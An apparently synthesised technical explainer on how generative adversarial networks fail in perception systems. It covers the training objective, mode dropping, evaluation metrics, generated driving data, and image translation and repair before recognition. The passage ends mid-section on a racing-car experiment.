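# Generative adversarial networks in real-world perception systems: how they fail, and how compute at deployment changes the failures

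## What a GAN is and where it sits in a perception system

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained together on a collection of examples, usually images. The generator produces new images. The discriminator receives a mix of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make these estimates more accurate and the generator to make them less accurate. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the Université de Montréal proposed the method in 2014, and it soon became a standard way of producing sharp synthetic photographs.

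A perception system is the chain of hardware and software that turns sensor readings into something a machine can act on, such as the outline of a pedestrian in a car's camera view or a reject signal on a production line. Near the end of the chain, a model called the recogniser takes an image and outputs labels, boxes, masks or control commands. A GAN is rarely the recogniser itself and more often generates the recogniser's training images or alters its input images. A GAN's mistake may therefore first become visible as a wrong output from the recogniser.

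### The training game

The generator $G$ starts from a vector of random numbers $z$ and computes an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ maps any image $x$ to a number between 0 and 1. *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge* (2022) restates the original objective in its usual form:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images values near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated images values near 0. The generator affects only the second term. Each training step draws a small batch of real images and a small batch of noise vectors, then adjusts the discriminator's parameters slightly to increase the objective and the generator's slightly to decrease it.

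Suppose the generator stands still for a moment, and let $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ be the density of its output. At a single image $x$ the objective contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1-D(x))$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

An image gets 0.75 if it is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output, and 0.5 if it is equally common in both. Goodfellow (2017) derives the same formula in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, on the condition that both densities are above zero everywhere. If neither the dataset nor the generator supplies an image, the discriminator is never trained on it, and its output for that image is undefined.

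When $D^*$ is substituted into the objective, the generator minimises $2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_{\text{gen}}) - \log 4$. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. In the ideal case, the generator therefore reproduces the population of training images exactly, and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image.

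Real networks fall short of this ideal. As Goodfellow points out, the convergence proof lets each function change freely at every point, but gradient descent changes shared parameters, so the convexity the proof relies on is lost. He gives a toy game in which one player lowers $xy$ by changing $x$ and the other raises it by changing $y$. The equilibrium is at the origin, but simultaneous small gradient steps circle it forever. The generator also receives hardly any gradient when the discriminator confidently gives generated images values near 0, because $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ is almost flat there. Practitioners therefore usually train the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which gives a strong gradient there. With this change, the game is no longer zero-sum, and the Jensen-Shannon account describes it only loosely.

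Many repairs followed. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue that most of them are unnecessary with the right loss. Their model, R3GAN, scores each generated image relative to a real one and penalises the squared gradient of the discriminator at both real and generated images. They prove that training with this loss converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium, but early training is usually too far away for the proof to apply. The proof requires the penalty on only one of the two kinds of image, but in their small experiment, training diverged quickly with the penalty on real images alone and stayed stable only with both.

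### What the objective rewards

In Goodfellow's account, the generator's loss function never refers directly to the training images. The generator learns about them only through the discriminator, which outputs a single number for each image. An image scores well if it looks like it could have come from the dataset.

He illustrates the benefit with a model that predicts the next frame of a video of a turning head. When the model is trained to minimise mean squared error, it outputs an average over the many positions the head might take, so the ears nearly vanish and the eyes blur. Adding a GAN loss makes the frame crisp, but the frame then shows only one possible position, and the adversarial term does not favour the one the head actually took.

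The GAN objective, by design, allows images that look real but don't match an actual scene. This is fine for a portrait of a person who does not exist, but a camera on a car is pointed at a particular street, with or without a particular cyclist. An image of that street can fully satisfy the discriminator and still be wrong about the cyclist. Content in a generated or restored image that the measurement does not support is often called hallucination, or more plainly, invented detail.

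### Conditional GANs: pix2pix and CycleGAN

To represent an actual street, the generator has to start from an image of it. A GAN that produces its output from a given input, with or without added noise, is called a conditional GAN. Image translation is the task of turning one kind of image (night, simulated, corrupted) into the corresponding image of another kind (day, real, clean). The vocabulary comes from two designs from 2016 and 2017.

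Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, introduced pix2pix, which learns from aligned pairs: an input $x$ and the correct output $y$ for the same scene. Its discriminator sees the input next to the real or generated output, so it can penalise a mismatch between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cGAN}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x,y) + \log(1-D(x,\hat{y}))\big]$$

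Here $\hat{y} = G(x,z)$ is the generated output, and the average runs over the training pairs and the noise.

A second term measures the absolute pixel-by-pixel difference from the correct output $y$, $\mathcal{L}_{L1} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y,z}\|y-G(x,z)\|_1$, and the full objective is $\min_G\max_D \mathcal{L}_{\text{cGAN}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{L1}$, with $\lambda = 100$. The L1 term pulls the generator's output toward $y$, but it can be computed only during training, because no correct output is available in use.

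Isola and colleagues tested the parts of the objective separately on street scenes. They generated photographs from label maps (images in which each pixel's colour stands for a class such as road, car or person), ran a segmentation network trained on real photographs over the results, and counted the pixels it labelled correctly. They also had the generator produce label maps from photographs and checked those maps directly.

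| Training loss | Labels to photograph, pixels correct | Photograph to labels, pixels correct |
|---|---|---|
| L1 only | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Conditional GAN only | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| L1 and conditional GAN | 0.66 | 0.83 |

Real photographs scored 0.80 on the first test. Training with a discriminator that did not see the input gave a score of 0.22, far below anything in the table, because the generator had collapsed to nearly the same picture for every label map. The adversarial loss helps in the first column, where many different photographs fit the same label map. It lowers accuracy in the second column, where, as in most perception tasks, each input has close to one correct output. The label maps it produced there looked right at a glance but contained many small objects that were not in the scene.

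Two other details of pix2pix matter for safety. Its discriminator examines patches of 70 by 70 pixels and averages the results, so it checks local texture but does not directly check whether distant parts of the image agree. Training with a discriminator that covered the full image gave a lower score (0.42 against 0.66). The generator also learned to ignore random noise supplied as an input, and noise injected into its layers produced only minor variation. An ambiguous input therefore yields practically one sharp image, with no sign that others were equally plausible. The worst outputs shown in the paper commonly result from sparse regions in the input or from unusual inputs.

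Aligned pairs are often impossible to collect. No one can photograph the same traffic at noon and at midnight. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, dropped the requirement with CycleGAN, which needs only a pile of images from domain $X$ and another from domain $Y$. It trains a generator $G$ from $X$ to $Y$, a second generator $F$ from $Y$ to $X$, and a discriminator for each domain. The adversarial losses alone would be nearly useless here, since a network with enough capacity could send the night images to any random shuffling of the day images and still match the day distribution perfectly. So CycleGAN adds a cycle-consistency loss, under which a round trip must return the original:

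$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\|F(G(x))-x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_{y}\|G(F(y))-y\|_1$$

The full objective is the sum of the two adversarial losses and $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}$, with $\lambda = 10$.

The round trip narrows the choice of mappings considerably but still leaves more than one. If a reversible rearrangement of the day images leaves their overall distribution unchanged, then applying it after $G$ and undoing it before $F$ leaves both adversarial losses the same, and a perfect round trip remains perfect. For example, $G$ could consistently turn vans into trucks and trucks into vans, and $F$ could turn them back, without changing the losses, provided the two were equally common and otherwise alike. The architecture presumably prevents most such swaps in practice, because its convolutional layers tend to carry the layout of the input through to the output, but the loss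 does not enforce this.

### Four places along the path of a camera frame

On a wet night, light reaches the sensor of a car's front camera, and the camera's processor converts the raw values into a colour image with noise, glare and smeared headlights. Software may clean or sharpen this image, and may then make it look more like daylight if the recogniser was trained mostly on daytime pictures. The recogniser outputs boxes for vehicles and people, and a planner uses the boxes to decide whether to brake. A monitor running alongside may score how unusual the frame is and hand control back to the driver if the score is too high. A GAN can enter this system at four points.

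The earliest place for a GAN is in preparing the training and test data, long before the drive. There it can supply images that are rare or expensive to collect. For example, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN, chosen for its stable training, to synthesise time-lapse images of embryos from a small dataset. When a GAN generates images from label maps, as pix2pix does, each synthetic photograph also comes with its labels. A GAN used to prepare data never processes live frames, but its errors can still affect the car through the recogniser's weights or through a test score that is too high.

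A GAN can also translate images before recognition, in which case it may run on every frame. The pix2pix experiments included converting images between day and night, learned from only 91 webcams, and converting thermal images to colour. If the generator drops an object, that object is missing from the image the recogniser receives.

Restoration happens closer to the sensor. It includes sharpening, super-resolution (computing a high-resolution image from a low-resolution one), and reconstructing a medical scan from incomplete measurements. It overlaps with translation, and removing rain from a picture could count as either. Super-resolution shows the problem most clearly. Many high-resolution images shrink to the same low-resolution one, so, as Goodfellow describes it, the model must put more information into the image than the input held. That information comes from the training distribution,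 the population of inputs from which the training examples were drawn.

The fourth place for a GAN is the monitor. A generator trained on ordinary frames should reproduce ordinary frames well and strange ones badly, so the difference between a frame and its closest reproduction can serve as an anomaly score. The discriminator's output can also be used directly as the score, but a truly strange frame doesn't meet the condition on the formula for $D^*$, because training never determined the discriminator's output for it.

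### GANs and diffusion models in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion models have overtaken GANs in much of image generation. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates an image by starting from pure noise and applying the network repeatedly. This repetition takes a lot of compute. *Improving Image-to-Image Translation via a Rectified Flow Reformulation* (Iizuka, Okamoto and Fukui, 2026) puts the usual number of steps at tens to hundreds, whereas a GAN needs a single pass.

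R3GAN is the best recent case for the older approach. Image quality is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as a pretrained classifier represents them. Lower is better. On photographs of faces at 256 by 256 pixels, Huang and colleagues report an FID of 2.75 for R3GAN in one pass. StyleGAN2, the GAN they started from, scores 3.78, and a latent diffusion model scores 4.98 with 200 passes. On ImageNet, a broad collection of labelled photographs, R3GAN scores 2.09 with the images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. EDM, a strong diffusion model from 2022, scores 2.23 with 79 passes.

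These results are good, but they support a narrower claim than the paper's title. The diffusion models in the face comparison date from about 2021 and 2022. Recall, a measure of how much of the real variety a model covers, was 0.59 for R3GAN on the small ImageNet images and about 0.63 for many diffusion models, so a little of the old problem of leaving out kinds of image (mode dropping) remains. Huang and colleagues had not tested the model on higher-resolution ImageNet or large text-to-image tasks, and they say it is unsuited to image editing as it stands. GANs that use an ImageNet-trained classifier inside the discriminator are also known to get better FID scores without their images looking better to people. FID compares whole sets of images, so a model could score well by generating plausible streets even if none matched the street in front of the camera. This makes FID a poor guide to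 three of the four uses above.

The adversarial loss has remained more widely used in restoration and translation. Iizuka and colleagues describe it as a common remedy for the blur that comes from training on pixel differences alone, but they list its drawbacks as an extra network, settings that depend on a delicate balance between generator and discriminator, unstable training, and artefacts. Their own method uses no discriminator. It feeds an ordinary restoration network a noisy version of the target along with the input, trains it with a reweighted pixel loss, and refines the output in about three steps when in use. If methods of this kind spread, speed will become a weaker argument for GANs, though three passes still take three times the computation of one, which can be too much for a small onboard processor.

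### Terms for what happens in use

A deployed system receives inputs that its makers did not choose. Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs received in use and the training distribution, caused, for example, by a new camera, a snowy winter or a city with unfamiliar road signs. An out-of-distribution input is a single input that the training distribution would produce rarely or never. An adversarial input is one that someone chose or altered to make a model fail, whereas the other two terms don't imply intent. An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the model's internals and black-box if not.

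How far a small change in the input can move the output has a standard measure, the Lipschitz constant. For a model $f$ it is the largest ratio of output change to input change:

$$L = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

With $L = 50$, a disturbance of size 0.01 can shift the output by at most 0.5. When one model feeds another, the product of their constants bounds the constant of the combined system, so a restorer with a constant of 20 in front of a recogniser with a constant of 50 allows amplification of up to 1,000 times. The actual amplification may be far smaller, because the changes that the restorer amplifies most need not be the ones to which the recogniser is most sensitive. A low constant also does not guarantee accuracy. The failed pix2pix variant that produced nearly the same picture for every input would have had a very low constant.

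Run-time compute, the computation the system uses to process one input, is one of three quantities that affect what can go wrong once the system is running, even if the model's weights never change. A GAN restorer typically needs one pass per input, while a diffusion model needs perhaps a hundred. Run-time compute also includes running a larger recogniser, or processing the same frame several times and comparing the answers.

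Search compute is the computation used to look for particular inputs or actions. A tester uses it to look for a frame on which the recogniser fails, and an attacker uses it in much the same way for a different purpose. A planner can use it too. Goodfellow describes agents that query a generative model with many candidate actions and pick the one with the best predicted result. Comparing more candidates makes such a planner more likely to find a good action, but also more likely to find one that only looks good because the prediction is wrong.

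Exposure is the number and variety of inputs the system receives. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour. A thousand cars driving two hours a day produce 216 million frames a day, so a failure with a probability of one in ten million per frame would occur about 22 times a day. A test on a million frames would most likely have shown none. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the 22 failures might be two or three separate events, each lasting a fraction of a second. Whether that is tolerable depends on how the planner handles a pedestrian who disappears for eight frames.

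## Generated images for training and testing: what the generator leaves out

Engineers usually use generated images for situations they have too few photographs of, such as heavy snow or a car that cuts in sharply. But GANs most easily leave out rare content. A mode is a cluster of similar examples, such as all street scenes with a cyclist, and mode dropping is a generator's failure to produce some of the modes in its training data. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, the generator produces little more than a single image.

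### Why an omission costs the generator so little

Suppose that a share $\delta$ of the real images shows a cyclist, and that a generator reproduces all the other images perfectly but never draws a cyclist. The formula for the optimal discriminator then gives

$$D^*(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1-\delta}{2-\delta} & \text{if } x \text{ shows no cyclist} \\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } x \text{ shows a cyclist} \end{cases}$$

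With $\delta = 0.001$, the discriminator gives every generated image a score of 0.49975. It recognises cyclist images as real with certainty, but the generator's loss depends only on generated images, and none of those contains a cyclist. The discriminator's output is the same for all of them, so no gradient points toward the missing content.

Leaving out cyclists raises the generator's objective by about $\delta \log 2$, from its minimum of $-1.3863$ to $-1.3856$. Training estimates the objective from small batches, and only about 6% of batches of 64 real images would include a cyclist. Making cars slightly more convincing could easily lower the objective by more than leaving out cyclists raises it.

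This calculation assumes a discriminator of unlimited capacity. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, examined what a limited one can detect. For a set $\mathcal{F}$ of discriminators, such as all those that one network architecture can represent, they define a distance between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$:

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{D\in\mathcal{F}} \big|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[D(x)]\big|$$

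The distance between two image distributions can be defined as the largest gap in average output that any discriminator in a given set achieves between them. By this measure, a sample of roughly $p\log p/\varepsilon^2$ images, where $p$ is the number of discriminator parameters, is provably within $\varepsilon$ of the whole distribution. Intuitively, a network with $p$ parameters can implement only so many meaningfully different discriminators, so a large enough sample gives nearly the right average for all of them at once.

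A generator that produced only the images in one such sample would therefore do nearly as well against these discriminators as one that reproduced the full distribution, even though it lacked everything the sample missed. More training images would not fix this, because these discriminators can barely distinguish the sample from the full distribution. But the theorem only permits large omissions and does not predict them, since the sample may itself be very large. For a discriminator with $p$ = 25 million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $p/\varepsilon^2$ alone is 2.5 billion images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, presents a related result, that a moderate number of generators combined can satisfy every discriminator in a restricted class, and notes that this leaves open whether they cover all modes.

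### What the average score hides

FID is computed from the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the classifier's feature vectors for real and generated images:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

In the cyclist example, the omission shifts the mean by $\delta$ times the distance between the average cyclist image and the average other image. If that distance is 10, the shift is 0.01 and the first term rises by its square, 0.0001. The second term also grows roughly with $\delta^2$ when $\delta$ is small, so omitting a group ten times rarer adds about a hundredth as much to the score. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) found that FID varied by up to 14% between consecutive training iterations of StyleGAN, which is about 0.4 at a score of 3.

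FID can also fail to reveal larger omissions. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues examined BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, and found that the classes "Lemon" and "Broccoli" had quite good FIDs although the generator had missed much of their variation. Real images within these classes vary little, so even a narrow range of generated images stays close to them in feature space. For faces, FID was nearly the same for a StyleGAN setup with good but less varied images and for one in which nearly every image was broken.

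*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposed splitting the score in two. In the version by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, precision is the probability that a generated image falls within the range of real images, and recall is the probability that a real image falls within the range of generated ones. To estimate these ranges, they convert 50,000 images of each kind into feature vectors, $\Phi_r$ for real and $\Phi_g$ for generated, and draw a ball around each vector that reaches its third-nearest neighbour in the same set. The function $f(\phi,\Phi)$ equals 1 if $\phi$ lies inside at least one ball of the set $\Phi$, and 0 otherwise:

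$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|\Phi_g|}\sum_{\phi\in\Phi_g} f(\phi,\Phi_r) \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{|\Phi_r|}\sum_{\phi\in\Phi_r} f(\phi,\Phi_g)$$

A generator that produced perfect images of cars and nothing else would have a precision near 1 and a low recall. But recall is an average over all the real images. If one in a thousand of them showed a cyclist, dropping every cyclist would lower recall from 1 to 0.999 at worst, so anyone who cares about cyclists has to compute recall separately for cyclist images.

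Recall also depends on whether the generator produces a kind of image, but is hardly affected by how often. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) describes an experiment that started with equal numbers of ten generated digits and replaced more and more of the digits 1 to 9 with zeros. Standard precision and recall did not change until all the other digits were gone, whereas FID rose as they were being replaced.

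Newer metrics have not resolved this problem. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of such metrics on simple artificial distributions with known answers. None of the six measures of variety behaved correctly when a generator merged two separate modes into one wide one. All the metrics missed a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical, and a street that is ordinary except for one small object may well be such a case. They conclude that the metrics can at best help to rank generators and that none can establish whether a generator is good enough. Real images are far more complex than these distributions, but Räisä and colleagues reply that a metric that fails on simple cases is unlikely to do better on hard ones. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) offers two new metrics in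 response. A rerun of the checks for that paper, with the original code but different random seeds, changed seven of the published pass-or-fail verdicts, so a single verdict is weak evidence.

### How researchers measured the omissions

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox to estimate how many distinct images a generator can produce. Two people in a group of 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday, and in general duplicates become likely once a sample reaches about the square root of the number of possibilities. Arora and Zhang generated a batch of images, used software to pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and looked at those pairs for near-duplicates. If batches of size $s$ often contain a near-duplicate pair, the generator probably produces only about $s^2$ different images.

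DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, was trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and its batches of 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests that it could produce about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the number of training photographs. ALI, which also learns to map images back to noise vectors, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which suggests a million distinct faces. For a GAN trained on small pictures of ten classes, a batch of only 50 generated cars had an even chance of containing a duplicate, which suggests about 2,500 distinct cars. The duplicated images did not closely resemble any training image, so the generators had not simply memorised their data. In a further, rough test, variety grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off, as the theory had suggested it might.

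The test can mislead if a generator produces one image very often but a huge variety of others, although that repetition is also a defect. The test also relies on people to judge which images count as duplicates, and it does not identify what content is missing.

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured which objects generators leave out. They ran a segmentation network over 10,000 generated and 10,000 real scenes and compared how many pixels each of 336 object classes covered. They summarised the differences as a distance calculated like FID, but from these pixel counts. For bedrooms, the distance from real photographs was 428 for WGAN-GP, 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for StyleGAN, compared with about 6 between two samples of real photographs. The newer generators were much closer to real photographs, but StyleGAN still produced too few doors, wardrobes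 and people.

A low pixel count could also mean that the generator draws people so badly that the segmentation network does not recognise them. To check, Bau and colleagues tried to reconstruct individual photographs using only the later layers of a generator. Every image a generator produces passes through those layers, so the full generator cannot produce anything that they cannot. The method reproduced the generator's own images almost perfectly, but its reconstructions of real church photographs left out large human figures and fences entirely.

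Rarity does not fully explain these gaps. People are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the generator under-represented people, not fountains. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) offers an explanation that fits this result. GAN training can behave like minimising a divergence that penalises implausible images heavily and missing ones only mildly, so the generator is penalised more for drawing a person badly than for leaving the person out.

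Later work changed the training to penalize omissions more heavily. *PacGAN* (2017) gives the discriminator several images at once so that it can detect a lack of variety. The paper tested this on StackedMNIST, a dataset whose images each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 equally common combinations. The method produced all 1,000 in every trial and added only 14,400 parameters to a discriminator of 4.3 million.

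Huang and colleagues got 693 of the 1,000 StackedMNIST combinations from a small network with the ordinary loss, and all 1,000 with the paired loss later used in R3GAN. They explain that the ordinary loss scores real and generated images separately, so a generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single decision boundary. Comparing each generated image with a real one maintains a boundary near every real image. The duplicate counts from 2017 are therefore a poor guide to a well-trained generator today. But digits are much easier to generate than people, and the combinations in StackedMNIST are all equally common, so a perfect score there is weak evidence about unusual street scenes.

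### Training on generated night images and cut-ins

Xu, Souly and Brahma (2021) tested whether GAN images could stand in for scarce driving data in *Reliability of GAN Generated Data to Train and Validate Perception Systems*. They recorded about eight hours of driving on Californian highways and labelled 3,959 images, only 299 of which were night scenes. Their first task was detecting cars, motorbikes and big vehicles at night. They used CycleGAN to turn labelled day images into night images, kept the original labels, and trained a standard detector, YOLOv5, on the result. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds more objects and draws fewer false boxes.

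A detector trained on 3,511 real day images scored 0.205 on real night images. Adding 3,511 generated night images raised this to 0.445 and left the daytime score about the same. With only 150 night images, the score was 0.379 for real ones and 0.343 for generated ones, a gap no larger than the variation between repeated training runs. The 150 real images therefore gave more than two-thirds of the gain from 3,511 generated ones, but Xu and colleagues could generate many images without any new labelling.

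Two refinements made little difference. The researchers worried that the detector might learn to associate the generator's artefacts with night, so they also added generated day images, which raised the night score from 0.445 to 0.450. Weighting vehicle pixels ten times as heavily in CycleGAN's cycle-consistency loss raised it to 0.455.

Night images were rare only in the labelled data. CycleGAN was trained first on other driving datasets, then on 1,800 unlabelled pairs of day and night images from the same camera. The method needs images of the target condition, though these can be unlabelled.

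The second task was recognising sharp cut-ins, where a vehicle abruptly changes lanes into the space ahead. The recordings held only 11, and Xu and colleagues kept all of them for testing. To make training examples, they used a game engine to move a vehicle's outline through label maps of real driving clips. They then used pix2pixHD, a higher-resolution successor to pix2pix, to turn the altered maps into realistic frames. A video classifier trained on 97 generated cut-ins, 110 generated normal clips and 94 real normal clips reached an accuracy of 0.76 on the 11 real cut-ins and 11 normal clips. It missed about a third of the cut-ins (a recall of 0.66). When they pasted only the generated vehicle into real frames, accuracy fell to 0.56, close to guessing. They suspect that the classifier had learned to detect colour differences around the pasted vehicle.

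These numbers are rough because they come from 22 clips. The GAN supplied the appearance, while people who knew what a cut-in looks like placed the rare event in the label map. The event therefore didn't have to come from the generator, although the generator may still render an unusual layout poorly.

### When the test images are generated

A generated test set can mislead in two ways. An artefact, such as smeared edges on a truck, can make a good recogniser fail on an image that no camera would have recorded. A bad recogniser can also pass because the generator never produced the hard case. An engineer can inspect a failed image and discard it if it looks wrong, but cannot inspect one that was never generated, so the bad recogniser goes into service. Low precision in the generator makes false failures more likely, and low recall makes false passes more likely.

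Xu and colleagues tested the detector trained only on day images with two sets of 149 images, one of real night scenes and the other of day scenes that CycleGAN had translated to night.

| Class | mAP, real night | mAP, generated night | Objects, real night | Objects, generated night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.189 | 0.392 | 2,055 | 996 |
| Big vehicle | 0.132 | 0.051 | 227 | 180 |
| Motorbike | 0.294 | 0.119 | 12 | 21 |
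| All | 0.205 | 0.188 | 2,294 | 1,197 |

The overall scores nearly agree only because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. With a pass mark of 0.3 for cars, this detector would have passed the generated test and failed the real one. With a pass mark of 0.2 for motorbikes, it would have failed the generated test and passed the real one, though a dozen motorbikes is too small a sample to support a conclusion.

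Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to the scenes, since the two sets contained different traffic. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the scenes from that of the translation, and they call the results inconclusive for validating perception models quantitatively. The generated images did reveal one weakness in the detector, which in both sets sometimes labelled the lower half of a truck as a car, perhaps because headlights illuminate only that part.

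In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2024) reduced the problem of differing scenes by comparing many recognisers. They took 40 segmentation networks trained only on Cityscapes, a dataset of European street scenes, and measured how well scores on generated images predicted scores on real images of each condition. To generate the images, they adapted a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, to produce photographs from Cityscapes label maps, and set the condition with a word such as "snow" in the text prompt. The table shows how strongly scores on these images correlated with real scores across the networks in each condition. For comparison, it also gives the correlations for the networks' ordinary Cityscapes scores and for scores on images from a larger diffusion model (SDXL) and a GAN (TSIT).

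| Real condition | Ordinary Cityscapes score | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | GAN (TSIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.93 | not tested |
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.89 | not tested |
| Rain | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Snow | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Night | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

For night and snow, the generated images were a far better guide than the ordinary test. For fog and Indian roads, images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 added nothing, but those from SDXL helped. The GAN was close behind the diffusion models, but training it required real images of the target conditions, whereas Loiseau and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion with Cityscapes images alone. Stable Diffusion had already been trained on a very large image collection, which presumably included many snow and night scenes. Testers therefore don't need to collect such images themselves, though this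 advantage may be smaller for conditions that few people have photographed.

Correlation measures whether generated images put the networks in roughly the right order. The correlation would be the same if every network's score on those images were 20 points too high. On real night images, the best versions of seven designs scored between about 12% and 40%. Even the top one labels night scenes poorly, which a correct ranking would not show. Loiseau and colleagues suggest using generated tests first to filter out weak prototypes, which requires only the ranking. They also imagine such tests eventually replacing real ones, which would require accurate absolute scores.

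They examined the effect of artefacts more directly by painting unfamiliar objects into Cityscapes images and checking whether the networks became less confident there. As a control, they painted in ordinary cars, and the networks responded to these much as they did to real cars, so the painting process was not the main cause of the lower confidence. Image quality still mattered. Correlations with real detection scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.86, depending on the measure, with 656 hand-picked images, and from 0.49 to 0.79 with all 23,040 images, which included partial objects and odd colours. Hand-picking made no clear difference when the same images were used to train a detector of unfamiliar objects. Artefacts seem to do less harm in training than in testing, where each one can count directly as a failure.

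None of this rules out false passes. Simulated images differ from what a real sensor records, partly in their content. Engineers call this difference the simulation-to-reality gap. In the weather tests, every generated scene took its layout from a Cityscapes label map. A prompt could add snow to the street, but the traffic was still that of an ordinary drive, with no snowplough and no car sliding sideways. Correlations became stable at about 500 images, but thousands more from the same label maps would not have added a snowplough or a sliding car. The painted objects extend the content, but only to things someone thought to name in a prompt.

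## Translating or repairing images before recognition

If a recogniser works well by day and badly at night, engineers can retrain it on real or generated night images, or they can leave it unchanged and alter the images it receives. In the second approach, a run-time translator converts each shifted camera frame into an image that resembles the recogniser's training images. For a frame $x$, a translator $r$ and a recogniser $h$, the system computes $h(r(x))$ instead of $h(x)$.

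This lets engineers keep a recogniser they have already tested and retrain only the translator when conditions change. But a discriminator that is not given the input frame cannot check whether the translated image shows the same scene. Preserving the scene therefore depends on the rest of the training, especially on whether the engineers had matching pairs of images.

### Making real images look simulated

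James, Wohlhart and colleagues used such pairs in an early test on real hardware, reported in *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim* (2018). They taught a robot arm to grasp objects entirely in simulation, then used a conditional GAN to make the real camera's images look simulated. They called the method Randomized-to-Canonical Adaptation Networks (RCAN).

Simulated images that exactly match photographs of a real tray of clutter aren't available, so the researchers made the training pairs in the simulator. At each time step, they froze the scene and rendered it twice. The canonical version had fixed lighting and plain colours for the tray, arm and background. The randomised version had random lighting and textures drawn from more than 5,000 images. The generator learned to turn the randomised version into the canonical one, using a pixel loss and a GAN loss much as in pix2pix. It also predicted a depth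 map and a mask of the objects. The generator needed no real images in training because the randomised versions varied so widely that a real photograph could look like another variation.

In the tests, each robot made 102 attempts to grasp five or six unfamiliar objects. The table compares RCAN with the same grasping method trained directly on plain or randomised simulated images.

| Training images | Success in simulation | Real success, no real training | After 5,000 real grasps | After 28,000 real grasps |
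|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 99% | 21% | 30% | not tested |
| Mild randomisation | 98% | 37% | 85% | not tested |
| Medium randomisation | 98% | 35% | 77% | not tested |
| Heavy randomisation | 98% | 33% | 85% | 92% |
| RCAN | 99% | 70% | 91% | 94% |

Without real training data, the translator roughly doubled the success rate. This advantage shrank quickly once the robots trained on real objects. A comparison system trained on 580,000 real grasps scored 87%, then 85% after 5,000 more, so differences of two points mean little.

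RCAN's main failure came from details the translator invented. A robot trained by this method normally detects when its closed gripper is empty, opens it and tries again. But the translator rendered the gripper less accurately from real images than from simulated ones, and the artefacts were hard to tell from a small object between the fingers, so the robot seldom tried again. Further training on 5,000 real grasps restored this behaviour, although it changed only the grasping network, not the translator. James and colleagues think this happened because the network received the original camera image alongside the translated one and could learn when to rely on the original. A recogniser that receives only the translated image cannot do this.

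### Repairing frames for a simulated racing car

Sobolewski, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Image Repair for Robust Visual Autonomous Racing*, used CycleGAN and pix2pix to repair camera images before they reached a driving network. This network, the controller, was trained only on clean images and outputs steering and throttle from the front camera of a simulated DonkeyCar, a small racing car. The researchers corrupted the images with darkness, salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels), rain, fog or snow, and measured the car's root-mean-square distance from the centre line of the track.

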